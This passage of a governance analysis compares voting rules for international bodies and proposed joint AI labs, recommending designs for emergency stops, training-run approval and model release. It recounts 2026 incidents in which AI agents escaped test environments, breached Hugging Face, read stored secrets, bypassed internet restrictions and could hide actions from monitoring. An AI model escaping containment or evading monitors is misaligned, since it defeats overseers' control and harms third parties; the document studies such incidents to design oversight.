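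In the model, 11 votes out of 12 is the right threshold only when it would also be right with perfect enforcement, as in the example above. This weakens the case for "minus any one" as a safe compromise. Suppose 8 votes would be the best threshold if members always complied, but losers would defect. Only unanimity removes that temptation; raising the threshold to 11 doesn't help. A member that loses still gains just as much by refusing to comply, and the organization is now less valuable to it because fewer good proposals pass.

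Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, because members who usually agree get more out of the organization and have more to lose by defecting. One might instead expect such members to be the ones who can accept unanimity.

The best rule depends on whether everyone must take part. If some members can act alone and keep the benefits to themselves, the best arrangement without enforcement is for the willing members to go ahead once there are enough of them. Maggi and Morelli's example is the euro, which other EU members adopted without Britain. Releasing information or technology is different because it would affect the objector whether or not the objector took part.

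Maggi and Morelli's main results also assume that members are equal. Caro-Burnett drops this assumption in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* and finds that, over a wide range of conditions, the best workable rule gives voting power to only some countries. Maggi and Morelli had suspected something similar, because a state that loses little when cooperation ends is hard to deter from defecting and may need a veto to stay in.

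### Bargaining, side payments and exit

In the probability model a text either passes or fails, but real objectors often trade their consent for something else. A Financial Times analysis, reported in Népszava's *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa*, describes several such trades over EU sanctions on Russia in 2026. In September, France asked the EU to take the billionaire Alisher Usmanov off its sanctions list. All 27 members had to agree to renew the list, so France could have endangered all of it by refusing. The EU removed him, and the next day Azerbaijan's president pardoned a French citizen serving ten years for spying. Diplomats connected the two events, but France did not confirm an exchange.

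Luxembourg then asked for Mikhail Fridman, who was claiming $16 billion from it over his frozen assets, to be taken off the list as well, and he was. The members renewed the measures against about 3,000 other people and organizations for three years, longer than usual, partly to avoid repeating the bargaining within months.

This renewal would count as a success for consensus in the model because no member blocked it. The model would not include what the other members gave up for it or why they wanted fewer renewals.

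Side payments can make unanimous agreement possible. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, on Econlib, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. If cleaner air is worth more to the residents than a filter costs the factory, they can pay for the filter and everyone can agree. Under unanimity, a proposal can then pass only if it creates enough benefit to compensate the losers. But compensation also rewards members for inventing objections. Maggi and Morelli find that payments make majority rule easier to sustain. They also find that a supporter may vote no in the hope of being paid, and that the winners may refuse to pay afterwards.

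Members can also trade support over time without any payment. In *Repeated Majority Voting*, Macé and Treibich show that members who vote together repeatedly may sometimes vote against their immediate preference to serve the group's long-term interest. This makes majority voting more efficient than it would be if each vote were isolated, and it gives another argument for supermajority rules. The probability model excludes this effect because it treats each decision in isolation.

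Finally, n can change because members can leave. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people who could easily move to another town would suffer less from bad local decisions and waste less effort on bargaining, since no one can lose more than the cost of moving. States can likewise quit an organization, and those with good alternatives can threaten to quit whenever they expect to lose. A rule that overrides one objector may therefore produce a decision but lead the objector to quit. The remaining members may be able to replace a tenth of the budget, but if the departing member supplied most of the equipment, they may be unable to carry out the decision.

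## What proposals for a joint AI lab say about vetoes and objections

Several writers have proposed international bodies to build or control advanced AI, but few have worked out how member states would make decisions. The most explicit rule on objections comes from a plan to restrict AI development rather than run a joint lab.

### A veto over a technical body

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of AI. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until they could do so safely.

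Any state could join the treaty, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs it. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) led by a Director-General would monitor AI chips and training and propose changes to the technical limits.

All "proactive" Council decisions require consensus, so either government can block one. The draft states, "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." It does not define "proactive", but the word presumably refers to decisions the Council initiates itself rather than its responses to the technical body (CTB). For those responses, Article III provides that "Each member of the Executive Council has veto power over decisions by the CTB".

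A proposal from the technical body can therefore go ahead unless the United States or China objects, much like a text under a silence procedure. Scher and colleagues think this would let specialists decide quickly while each Council member could still overrule them.

However, Article III sets no deadline for the veto. At NATO or the OSCE, members can no longer block a text once the silence period ends, but here a government could apparently object weeks later. A company that had permission to use a new training method would not know when the permission became final. Members would also have less influence over the text. NATO allies usually negotiate a draft before the silence period starts, but the technical body could present the two governments with a decision they had never discussed.

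If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also make emergency changes to the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, and either government can veto that approval. Ordinary technical proposals, by contrast, stand if the Council does nothing.

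The draft doesn't make clear whether a member can veto an emergency change during those 30 days. The general veto covers the technical body's decisions without exception, but the emergency clause mentions a veto only for what happens afterwards. If the general veto applies from the first day, either government can end an emergency change at any time during the 30 days. Article III also doesn't stop the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31.

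The draft has a different rule for individual training runs, which it measures by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, unless the technical body grants an exception. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, so a run can't start if either inspector does nothing.

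Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties have to approve changes. For example, if each member had an independent 5 percent chance of objecting, two members would reach consensus 90 percent of the time and 15 members only 46 percent. But the United States and China are rivals, so 5 percent is probably far too low for either of them.

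Their veto also applies to appointments. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and Article III has no procedure for when members can't agree on a successor. Only the Director-General can make the emergency decisions, so a government that disliked those decisions could block the appointment of a successor, as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges.

### A version with majority votes

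A related draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the two vetoes with majority voting. Under its *Article III*, the Council would have 15 members with one vote each: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two-year terms. The five would have permanent seats but, unlike at the UN, no veto.

If the technical staff proposed a change, the Director-General would try to bring the Council to consensus. If the Council didn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide, so a lone objector could delay the change by a day but not stop it. In 2020, the UN Secretariat suggested a similar rule that would let the General Assembly vote if a silence procedure failed.

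The Council would need ten members present to act, so as few as six votes could decide a technical change. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would require a two-thirds vote. The Director-General would have the same 30-day emergency power, but a majority could extend a change even if the United States or China opposed it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cautions that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offers its text as an illustration. Its rule would work faster, but the two governments whose participation matters most would have to accept being outvoted on their own AI industries.

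### Members and votes in the lab proposals

Proposals for a joint AI lab differ greatly in how much they specify. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that can do most of what people can.

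The United States and China might champion MAGIC, and every other country could join. All members would take part in the ban and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify a voting rule, voting weights or a veto. A government deciding whether to join could not tell from their plan whether it could stop a project it thought dangerous, or whether others could stop one it wanted.

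Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more precise, though the research group describes it as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* left membership and voting shares to future work.

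The new plan has nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group because it thinks this would make China more likely to join.

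Each country's votes would depend on its share of the project. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later investors could buy another 23 percent, and the last 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

A European plan spreads the votes more evenly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a lab that would bring together countries from the European Union and the wider European Economic Area with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

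Each full member would have one representative on the governing board, with votes partly weighted by how much it had invested. The blueprint does not specify the formula. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. A second tier of members would pay less, work only on less sensitive research and have no vote. Unusually, the board would have to approve each government's choice of representative by a supermajority, so the other members could reject a country's delegate.

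The original CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions of its Council need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. The blueprint uses CERN's name but does not give large and small contributors an equal vote.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow in stages, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join. An ally that depended on the partnership for chips could therefore have a strong reason not to object when members disagreed, even if it had a formal veto.

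### What it takes to block a decision

Under the Intelsat plan, most decisions need only a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could pass or block any of them alone. Forethought deliberately gives other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions and lets the United States run the project from day to day. Forethought thinks this would make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the United States.

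The decisions reserved for wider agreement include which company develops the AI, what limits members put on its goals, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers produced by training that let anyone with a copy run it), and whether to change the treaty. These decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the plan's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a decision. The United States could also block one alone, because its votes exceed a third of the total.

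The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the second test, which could remove most of the restraint on Washington. Before anyone else invests, the founders hold 67 percent of all shares, including the United States' 52 percent. If only the founders' shares carry votes, the United States has 78 percent of the votes and can take every major decision by itself. It would still have slightly more than two-thirds if the 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing also carried votes. Selling shares to companies would not reduce its share of the votes, since companies can't vote.

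Forethought also describes the American share as 52 percent of votes, not just of shares. If that voting share were fixed, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points for a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15 between them, so it would need either all of them or support from later investors. With the founders' test in place, it would need five other founders, whatever happened to the shares.

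The list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run. A responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards an AI must have as it becomes more capable, would need two-thirds of the votes. Within that policy, the United States could probably decide alone whether to continue a run.

Petropoulos and colleagues also propose that an Executive Director manage the lab's daily work while the board handles strategic matters such as expansion and the release of powerful models. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Some strategic decisions might need separate supermajorities of all full members and of the founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on the lab's purpose.

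Whether one large contributor could block a decision would depend on the exact thresholds, which the founding governments would negotiate. If the threshold were two-thirds, a country with 35 percent of the weighted votes could block a decision alone, even if no clause gave it a veto. Smaller members would need partners to do the same.

### Emergency stops

Under the Intelsat plan, a government that lost a vote might still be able to shut down the project's computers. The data centres would be spread across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Forethought wants the switches to protect the other members if the United States tried to seize the project after creating AGI.

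If one leader could use the switches alone, each founder would have a veto over continuing any work, including work that Washington had approved by simple majority. New Zealand could physically stop work that it could never block by voting. The plan doesn't specify whether a leader would need a reason or another government's agreement, or who could turn the data centres back on. The draft treaty doesn't mention the switches, so their legal status would be uncertain when a government wanted to use one.

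As a further safeguard, the plan would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, if engineers can make this work. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. Unlike under a silence procedure, not answering would count against the proposal, so four governments that didn't respond would keep the model locked just as four that refused would.

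MAGIC has a similar default for research. It would first try to match existing AI with systems it could prove safe. If it couldn't, it would stop building and wait for new evidence before starting again. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would judge the proof. In *Taking control* (2023), another account of MAGIC, work goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. Requiring every leader to agree would let one of them keep the lab idle for years, while majority rule could leave a government part-owner of a system it considered unsafe.

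Petropoulos and colleagues propose that members agree on their response before a crisis. A safety framework would set the capability levels at which the lab must tighten its security or monitoring. A separate governance plan would list events that trigger changes in how the lab is run, such as extra oversight before a very powerful model's release. The board would approve both in advance. NATO's allies did much the same when they approved regional defence plans in 2023. Both approaches cover only the dangers that members foresaw. The blueprint gives no individual government the power to order an emergency stop.

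### When the objector is the one at fault

The plans are weakest when one member's own conduct is at issue, the situation the consensus-minus-one rule was written for. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so read literally, the draft would let the United States or China cancel a pause on its own run.

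Challenge inspections, in which inspectors check a suspected violation, raise the same difficulty. The Council has to approve them, and Article III, taken alone, would let either government block an inspection of itself. Removing the accused state's veto would not help much, because in a Council of two its main rival would then decide alone. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem by having both governments continue their own intelligence gathering and verification, so neither depends entirely on the Council. The related draft, in its own Article III, lets a majority approve an inspection, and the accused government has one vote in 15.

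The Intelsat plan treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could block any measure against itself with its 52 percent of the vote. That helps explain why Forethought relies on switches and encryption to restrain the United States, since they work without its vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose the strongest penalties for member countries. The lab could suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches, expel it. They cite Russia's veto at the UN as a warning about organizations that lack such powers. They don't specify what majority would be needed or whether the accused country could vote. Experience with Article 7 of the EU Treaty suggests that both points would matter a great deal.

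Their examples of a serious breach are unauthorized technology transfer and "deliberate obstruction of CERN for AI's mission". Unauthorized transfer is fairly easy to define, but the obstruction clause could be used against a government that repeatedly objected to releasing models because it sincerely thought them dangerous. Unless the rules protected good-faith objections, members might keep quiet to protect their seats.

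### The rules compared

None of these decision rules goes by the name of silence procedure or consensus minus one.

| Proposal | Who decides | Votes | Who can block | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | a Council of the United States and China, which can expand | consensus | either government | the Director-General can change key limits for 30 days |
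| Related draft (*Article III*) | a Council of 15 states | one each; mostly simple majority | no single state | the same 30-day power |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | not specified | not specified | not specified | building stops if safety is unproven; no named judge |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | nine founders and later investor countries | by share; 52% for the United States | the United States; on major decisions also any four founders, though not in the draft treaty | kill switches open to all founders' leaders |
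| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | European states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | partly by investment | a large enough minority on major decisions; threshold left open | triggers agreed in advance; no stop for a single state |

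## Which device fits which decision in a joint AI lab

The plans for a joint AI lab mostly sort decisions into major and minor ones. That division is too coarse, because major decisions differ in how urgent they are and whether they can be undone. An emergency stop may have to happen within minutes. Releasing a model can't be undone, but the lab could take months to decide on it.

The rules below are a suggested design. They don't come from any of those plans, but they borrow from organizations that have tried similar rules. They assume that 12 states own the lab and have one vote each. The numbers, such as nine votes or 72 hours, are judgements that the founding members could reasonably change.

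### Which way silence counts

A joint lab could let a training run start unless a member objects, or it could stop the run on a set date unless every member agrees to continue. A member that opposes the run can block it under either rule, so the rules differ only in how they treat a member that doesn't answer, perhaps because its ministries are arguing or nobody has read the message. The first rule counts that member as a supporter of the run, and the second counts it as an opponent.

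Treating silence as consent to continue a run protects members that want the run from colleagues who reply slowly. Requiring every member to approve by the deadline protects members that need more time to form a view, but it can stop a run that everyone wants. If all 12 members want the run to continue and each independently has a 5 percent chance of missing the deadline, the run is certain to continue under the first rule but has only a 54 percent chance under the second.

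Requiring everyone's consent to continue a long run would also let any member ask for a concession each time the run came up for renewal. A rule that continued the run unless all members agreed to stop it would be worse because, like reverse consensus at the WTO, it would let a single member keep the run going.

Silence should lead to an outcome that members can undo. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a paused run from the last copy and lose only time. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A run that has just started falls in between, because the lab can halt it only if someone notices a problem and has the power to act. Members can therefore safely let silence start a run only if it is easy to stop.

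OpenAI adopted a cautious default in August 2026. Staff who receive a serious alert must pause the run or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The monitoring behind this rule adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

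### How little time there was in 2026

OpenAI introduced that rule after a serious failure in July 2026. While it was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves), the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how slowly people noticed and responded. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led staff to discover them came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day, and stopped all training of the model mainly responsible on 25 July.

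Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. That would be quick for an international organization, but in that time the agents read 956 items in OpenAI's store of passwords and other secrets and took full control of a machine outside their own environment.

In the breach of Hugging Face, agents first extracted confidential data from one of the company's servers at 04:38 on 11 July and had downloaded its source code by 00:50 on 13 July, less than two days later. If governments had put a proposal to stop the agents under a 72-hour silence procedure when the first data was extracted, the deadline would have passed more than a day after the agents had the source code.

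OpenAI caught the next incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's account, describes confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

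| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first get online | 8 July | 20 September |
| Alert that led to discovery | 19 July, 11 days later | within 15 minutes |
| First stop | about 5½ hours after the alert | about 2½ hours after a person acknowledged the alert |
| Wider pause in training | 25 July, for the main model and those derived from it | by 25 September, for all of OpenAI's most capable models |

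The start of September's wider pause is slightly unclear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to pause to Friday 25 September. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began on the day of the incident.

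No group of 12 governments could have responded within 18 minutes. Staff and automatic systems have to make the first stop, which the governments can review afterwards. In August, OpenAI similarly called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It also promised to clarify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart. A lab with 12 owners would have even more reason to settle both in advance.

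### Rules for five decisions

| Decision | Rule | Deadline | Effect of one objection | If members do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine spending within the budget | silence procedure, minus any one | five working days | the lab records it; a second objection leads to a vote | the spending goes ahead |
| Starting a large training run | silence procedure, with an objection that lapses | 72 hours | the run waits 72 hours, or longer if the objector gives written reasons | the run starts |
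| Emergency stop | any member, the lab's director or an automatic monitor can order it | none | none; nobody can veto the stop | work resumes after 72 hours |
| Releasing or sharing a model | nine of 12 votes in favour for access the lab can withdraw; all 12 for the weights | at least 30 days to examine the model | blocks release of the weights only | the model stays in the lab |
| Suspending a member | nine of the other 11 vote in favour | at least 14 days for the accused to reply | none, unless two others join it | the member keeps its rights |

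Routine spending, such as on office equipment, can go ahead over one member's objection because that member loses very little. If two members object, the item would go to a vote and need the support of nine of the 12 members. The annual budget should need the same majority. If it falls short, last year's budget should continue but be adjusted for inflation, which the OSCE's interim budgets were not.

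Starting a large run deserves more protection, but a short silence period adds little delay. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 72-hour silence period would use up less than 2 percent of that lead. Members' silence should be enough to start a run only if the run stays within safety limits they have already approved. The lab should also count closely related runs as one, or its managers could split a large run into pieces too small to need consent.

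For an emergency stop, one member's order is enough because waiting could be disastrous, while a mistaken stop only delays work. Delays still matter, however. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A stop therefore lapses after 72 hours unless a member or the director renews it with written reasons. Each member may order one stop per run without giving reasons, so 12 hostile members could delay a run by at most 36 days before having to justify each further stop.

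Once someone renews a stop with reasons, work should restart only after nine members vote for it. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that restarting can be as dangerous as starting. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. It took the store offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store.

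Releasing a model needs active consent because members can't opt out of the effects. If the lab publishes the weights, a country that voted against will face the same cyberattacks or other misuse as one that voted in favour. Requiring all 12 votes to publish would let one member hold out for a concession. But nine votes would still let the lab offer the model through its own servers, where it could cut off users later, so the holdout would have less leverage.

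Shared control over release has a small precedent. OpenAI (2023) described a joint safety board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's release of models above a certain capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Each company still decided for itself whether to train a model. An arrangement between two business partners is weak evidence of how 12 governments would behave, but requiring joint approval for release and not for training makes sense because release is much harder to reverse.

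Suspension is the only one of the five decisions that calls for consensus minus one, but the OSCE's version would let a single ally protect the accused member. If suspension required nine votes, two allies could not block it, but three could. The first penalty should remove only the member's vote on the matter in dispute, and it should expire after 90 days unless nine members vote to renew it, so that it can't continue by default as Yugoslavia's suspension did. An objection made through the proper procedure should never be grounds for suspension. If a member seems to be copying a model's weights, the director should be able to cut off that member's access immediately for 72 hours while the others consider the evidence.

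### One objection at hour 60

Suppose the lab proposes a training run at noon on a Monday, and all 12 members confirm they have received the text. The silence period ends at noon on Thursday. At midnight on Wednesday, 60 hours in, one member objects.

Under a plain silence procedure, the proposal fails at once, and the run can't start even if eleven governments support it. The lab can revise the plan and try again, but even if it did so within the hour, the new 72 hours would end at about hour 132, late on Saturday night. The objector could then object again without ever having to explain why.

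Under "minus any one", the objection alone does not stop the run, which starts at noon on Thursday unless a second member objects. The objector has 12 hours to find a partner among governments that had relied on someone else to object, and much of that time is night in many capitals. A lab using this rule should extend the deadline so that members always have 24 hours after a first objection, in this case until the end of Thursday.

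Under a lapsing objection, the run waits until hour 132, 72 hours after the objection, which gives the objecting government more time if that is all it needed. If it has sent no written reasons by then, the run starts, five and a half days after the lab proposed it.

If the objector does give reasons, an independent panel of technical reviewers has seven days to examine them, which takes the process to hour 300. If the panel finds the danger real, the run cannot start until the lab changes its plan to the panel's satisfaction. Otherwise the members have another 24 hours to vote, and the run starts if nine vote in favour. Members who don't vote at this stage count against the run, although silence counted in its favour at the beginning.

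| Rule | Earliest start if the objector won't give way | What the objector needs to prevent the run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain silence procedure | never | nothing further |
| Minus any one | hour 72, or hour 84 with the extension | a second objector |
| Objection that lapses | hour 132 without reasons; about hour 324 with them | support from the panel, or fewer than nine votes for the run |

The third rule suits a training run best. Under it, serious worries get a proper examination, and a member that is merely bargaining has to invent a technical reason and defend it before specialists. The longest route takes 13.5 days, about 7 percent of a six-month lead, which is tolerable for a run that will last weeks or months, provided objections are fairly rare.

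Under this rule, unlike the UN's time limit on holds, a lone member eventually loses unless the reviewers agree with it. Governments that want an absolute veto over every run would have to choose a plain silence procedure and accept that many runs would never start.

### Can governments judge a run in three days?

Most foreign ministries have nobody who can assess a training plan, and they won't gain that expertise in three days. Even OpenAI's specialists needed much longer to understand what their agents were doing. On 27 June, responders found agents using the software store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The company didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until more than three weeks later.

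Asking members to predict how a model will behave is therefore unrealistic. During the 72 hours they should check something simpler, such as whether the lab has completed the tests members required and whether the independent reviewers have raised concerns. The lab should send the technical file at least two weeks before the silence period opens. Small states could share advisers, or ask another member's safety institute to review the file for them.

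Members will still miss things, especially dangers that no test was designed to find. This is another reason to let a run start easily only where it can also stop easily. A government that learns something new in the third week of a run shouldn't have to persuade 11 others before the run can be stopped.

### The state that hosts the computers

A host state controls the site, the power supply and the police, so it can ignore a vote. It can stop a run by switching off the electricity, which gives it a veto outside the rules. This does limited harm, since the other members can usually move a saved copy of the model elsewhere. It is worse if the host keeps a run going after the other members have ordered a stop.

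Scher and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers can build tamper-resistant controls into the hardware. Inspectors can't overpower a government, and a host can expel them, as Yugoslavia did with the CSCE's mission in 1993, but an expulsion would be visible. The founding treaty could require the other members to respond by stopping chip shipments and withdrawing their staff, without a further vote.

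Spreading the computers over several countries would help more. If no single country had enough of them for the largest runs, a host that seized its share would have only part of a lab. Large runs across distant sites are harder to organize, so this protection would slow the lab down. If one country insists on hosting everything, the other 11 should assume that their votes on stopping a run are largely advisory.

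Hosts and lab managers can also keep problems quiet. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website that holds health statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. Members should receive serious alerts at the same time as the lab's staff, or their right to order an emergency stop will be of little use.

### Rival blocs and members that leave

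Suppose the 12 members split into two blocs of six that distrust each other. Removing one member's veto does nothing, because the other five in that bloc can still object. A threshold of nine votes doesn't help either, because each bloc has six votes and needs only four to block a run. The lab would spend most of its time on routine work, and large runs would start only when both blocs wanted them.

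States can reduce the damage by agreeing on the first few runs and their safety limits before they join, while each side still needs the other's signature. They can also negotiate packages in which each bloc gets a run it wants. Letting one bloc go ahead alone is less attractive here than it was with constructive abstention over arms for Ukraine, because staying out of a run doesn't protect a country from what escapes from it. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

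If the blocs still can't agree on anything important, a joint lab is probably the wrong project for them. A shared body that tests models or inspects data centres would require less trust.

A single outvoted member might leave. Encryption could stop it from taking the weights, but its researchers would take home what they had learned, and no exit rule can prevent that. With leads of around six months, that knowledge could help a rival project considerably.

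The lab can give members fewer reasons to leave. A member that loses a vote on a run should be allowed to withhold its own money and computers from that run, so it doesn't have to resign to avoid taking part. Access to the lab's models and chips should end on the day a member gives notice. A wider agreement on chips would also make leaving less useful. Scher and colleagues propose banning, outside monitored facilities, any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025. Under such a rule, a departing government would struggle to train a competing model in secret.

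None of these devices would stop a member that supplied most of the computers from leaving if it decided it could do better alone. The other members could protect themselves only by avoiding such heavy dependence on it from the start.

### When the lone objector is right

A consensus-minus-one rule may override the only member that has seen the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The company later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anyone who had insisted on stopping the test that day would have been right, but could well have been the only person objecting.

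A vote of 11 governments against one may be weak evidence that the majority is right, because most of the 11 would rely on the same briefing from the lab. It would be stronger evidence if each had examined the run for itself. The lone member may also have information the others lack, for example from its intelligence service.

This is the main reason for giving the panel of reviewers real power. An objector needs to convince only the panel, whatever the other members want. The reviewers should not work for the lab, and they should stay in office until their successors arrive, so that no government can empty the panel by blocking appointments. A member that loses before the panel can still order an emergency stop during the run if new evidence appears.

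The panel could be wrong too, and it might face pressure to approve an expensive run. A lone veto would be safer in those cases, but it would also stop many harmless runs, and frustrated members might move their best work to national labs where the objector had no say. Which danger is greater depends on how capable the models are. If the members believe that a single run could cause a catastrophe, they should require all 12 to vote in favour of it.

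### Protecting members that stay silent

A silence procedure is fair only if silence means that a government has seen the text and decided to let it pass. Each member should name two officials who can receive proposals at any hour, and one of them should acknowledge each text. The silence period would start when all 12 members had acknowledged the text. A government could block a proposal by refusing to acknowledge it, so the period should start anyway after three days of attempts to reach that government by telephone.

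The silence period also needs to allow for office hours. A 72-hour period that opens on a Friday evening contains only one working day in most countries. If the lab opened these periods only on Mondays and Tuesdays, officials in every capital would have at least two full working days to respond, apart from public holidays.

Giving written reasons can also be difficult, because the best evidence may be secret. A government that has learned from a spy about a flaw in the lab's security can't explain this to 11 others. It should be able to send its reasons to reviewers with security clearance, who would tell the members only whether the concern was serious. The lab should keep objectors' names from the public, as NATO does, but members will need to know who objected so they can negotiate.

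Some decisions should never pass by silence, however long the deadline:

- releasing a model or giving new users access to it
- restarting work after a stop that someone has renewed with reasons
- loosening the safety limits on training
- suspending a member or extending its suspension
- changing any of these rules

The decision to restart is the easiest of these to neglect, because by then the lab's staff will want to get back to work. During its September pause, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its repaired environment. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October, but did not describe the work publicly until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

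The day before, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. In a joint lab, the reviewers should test the repairs and send members the results before anyone votes to restart.
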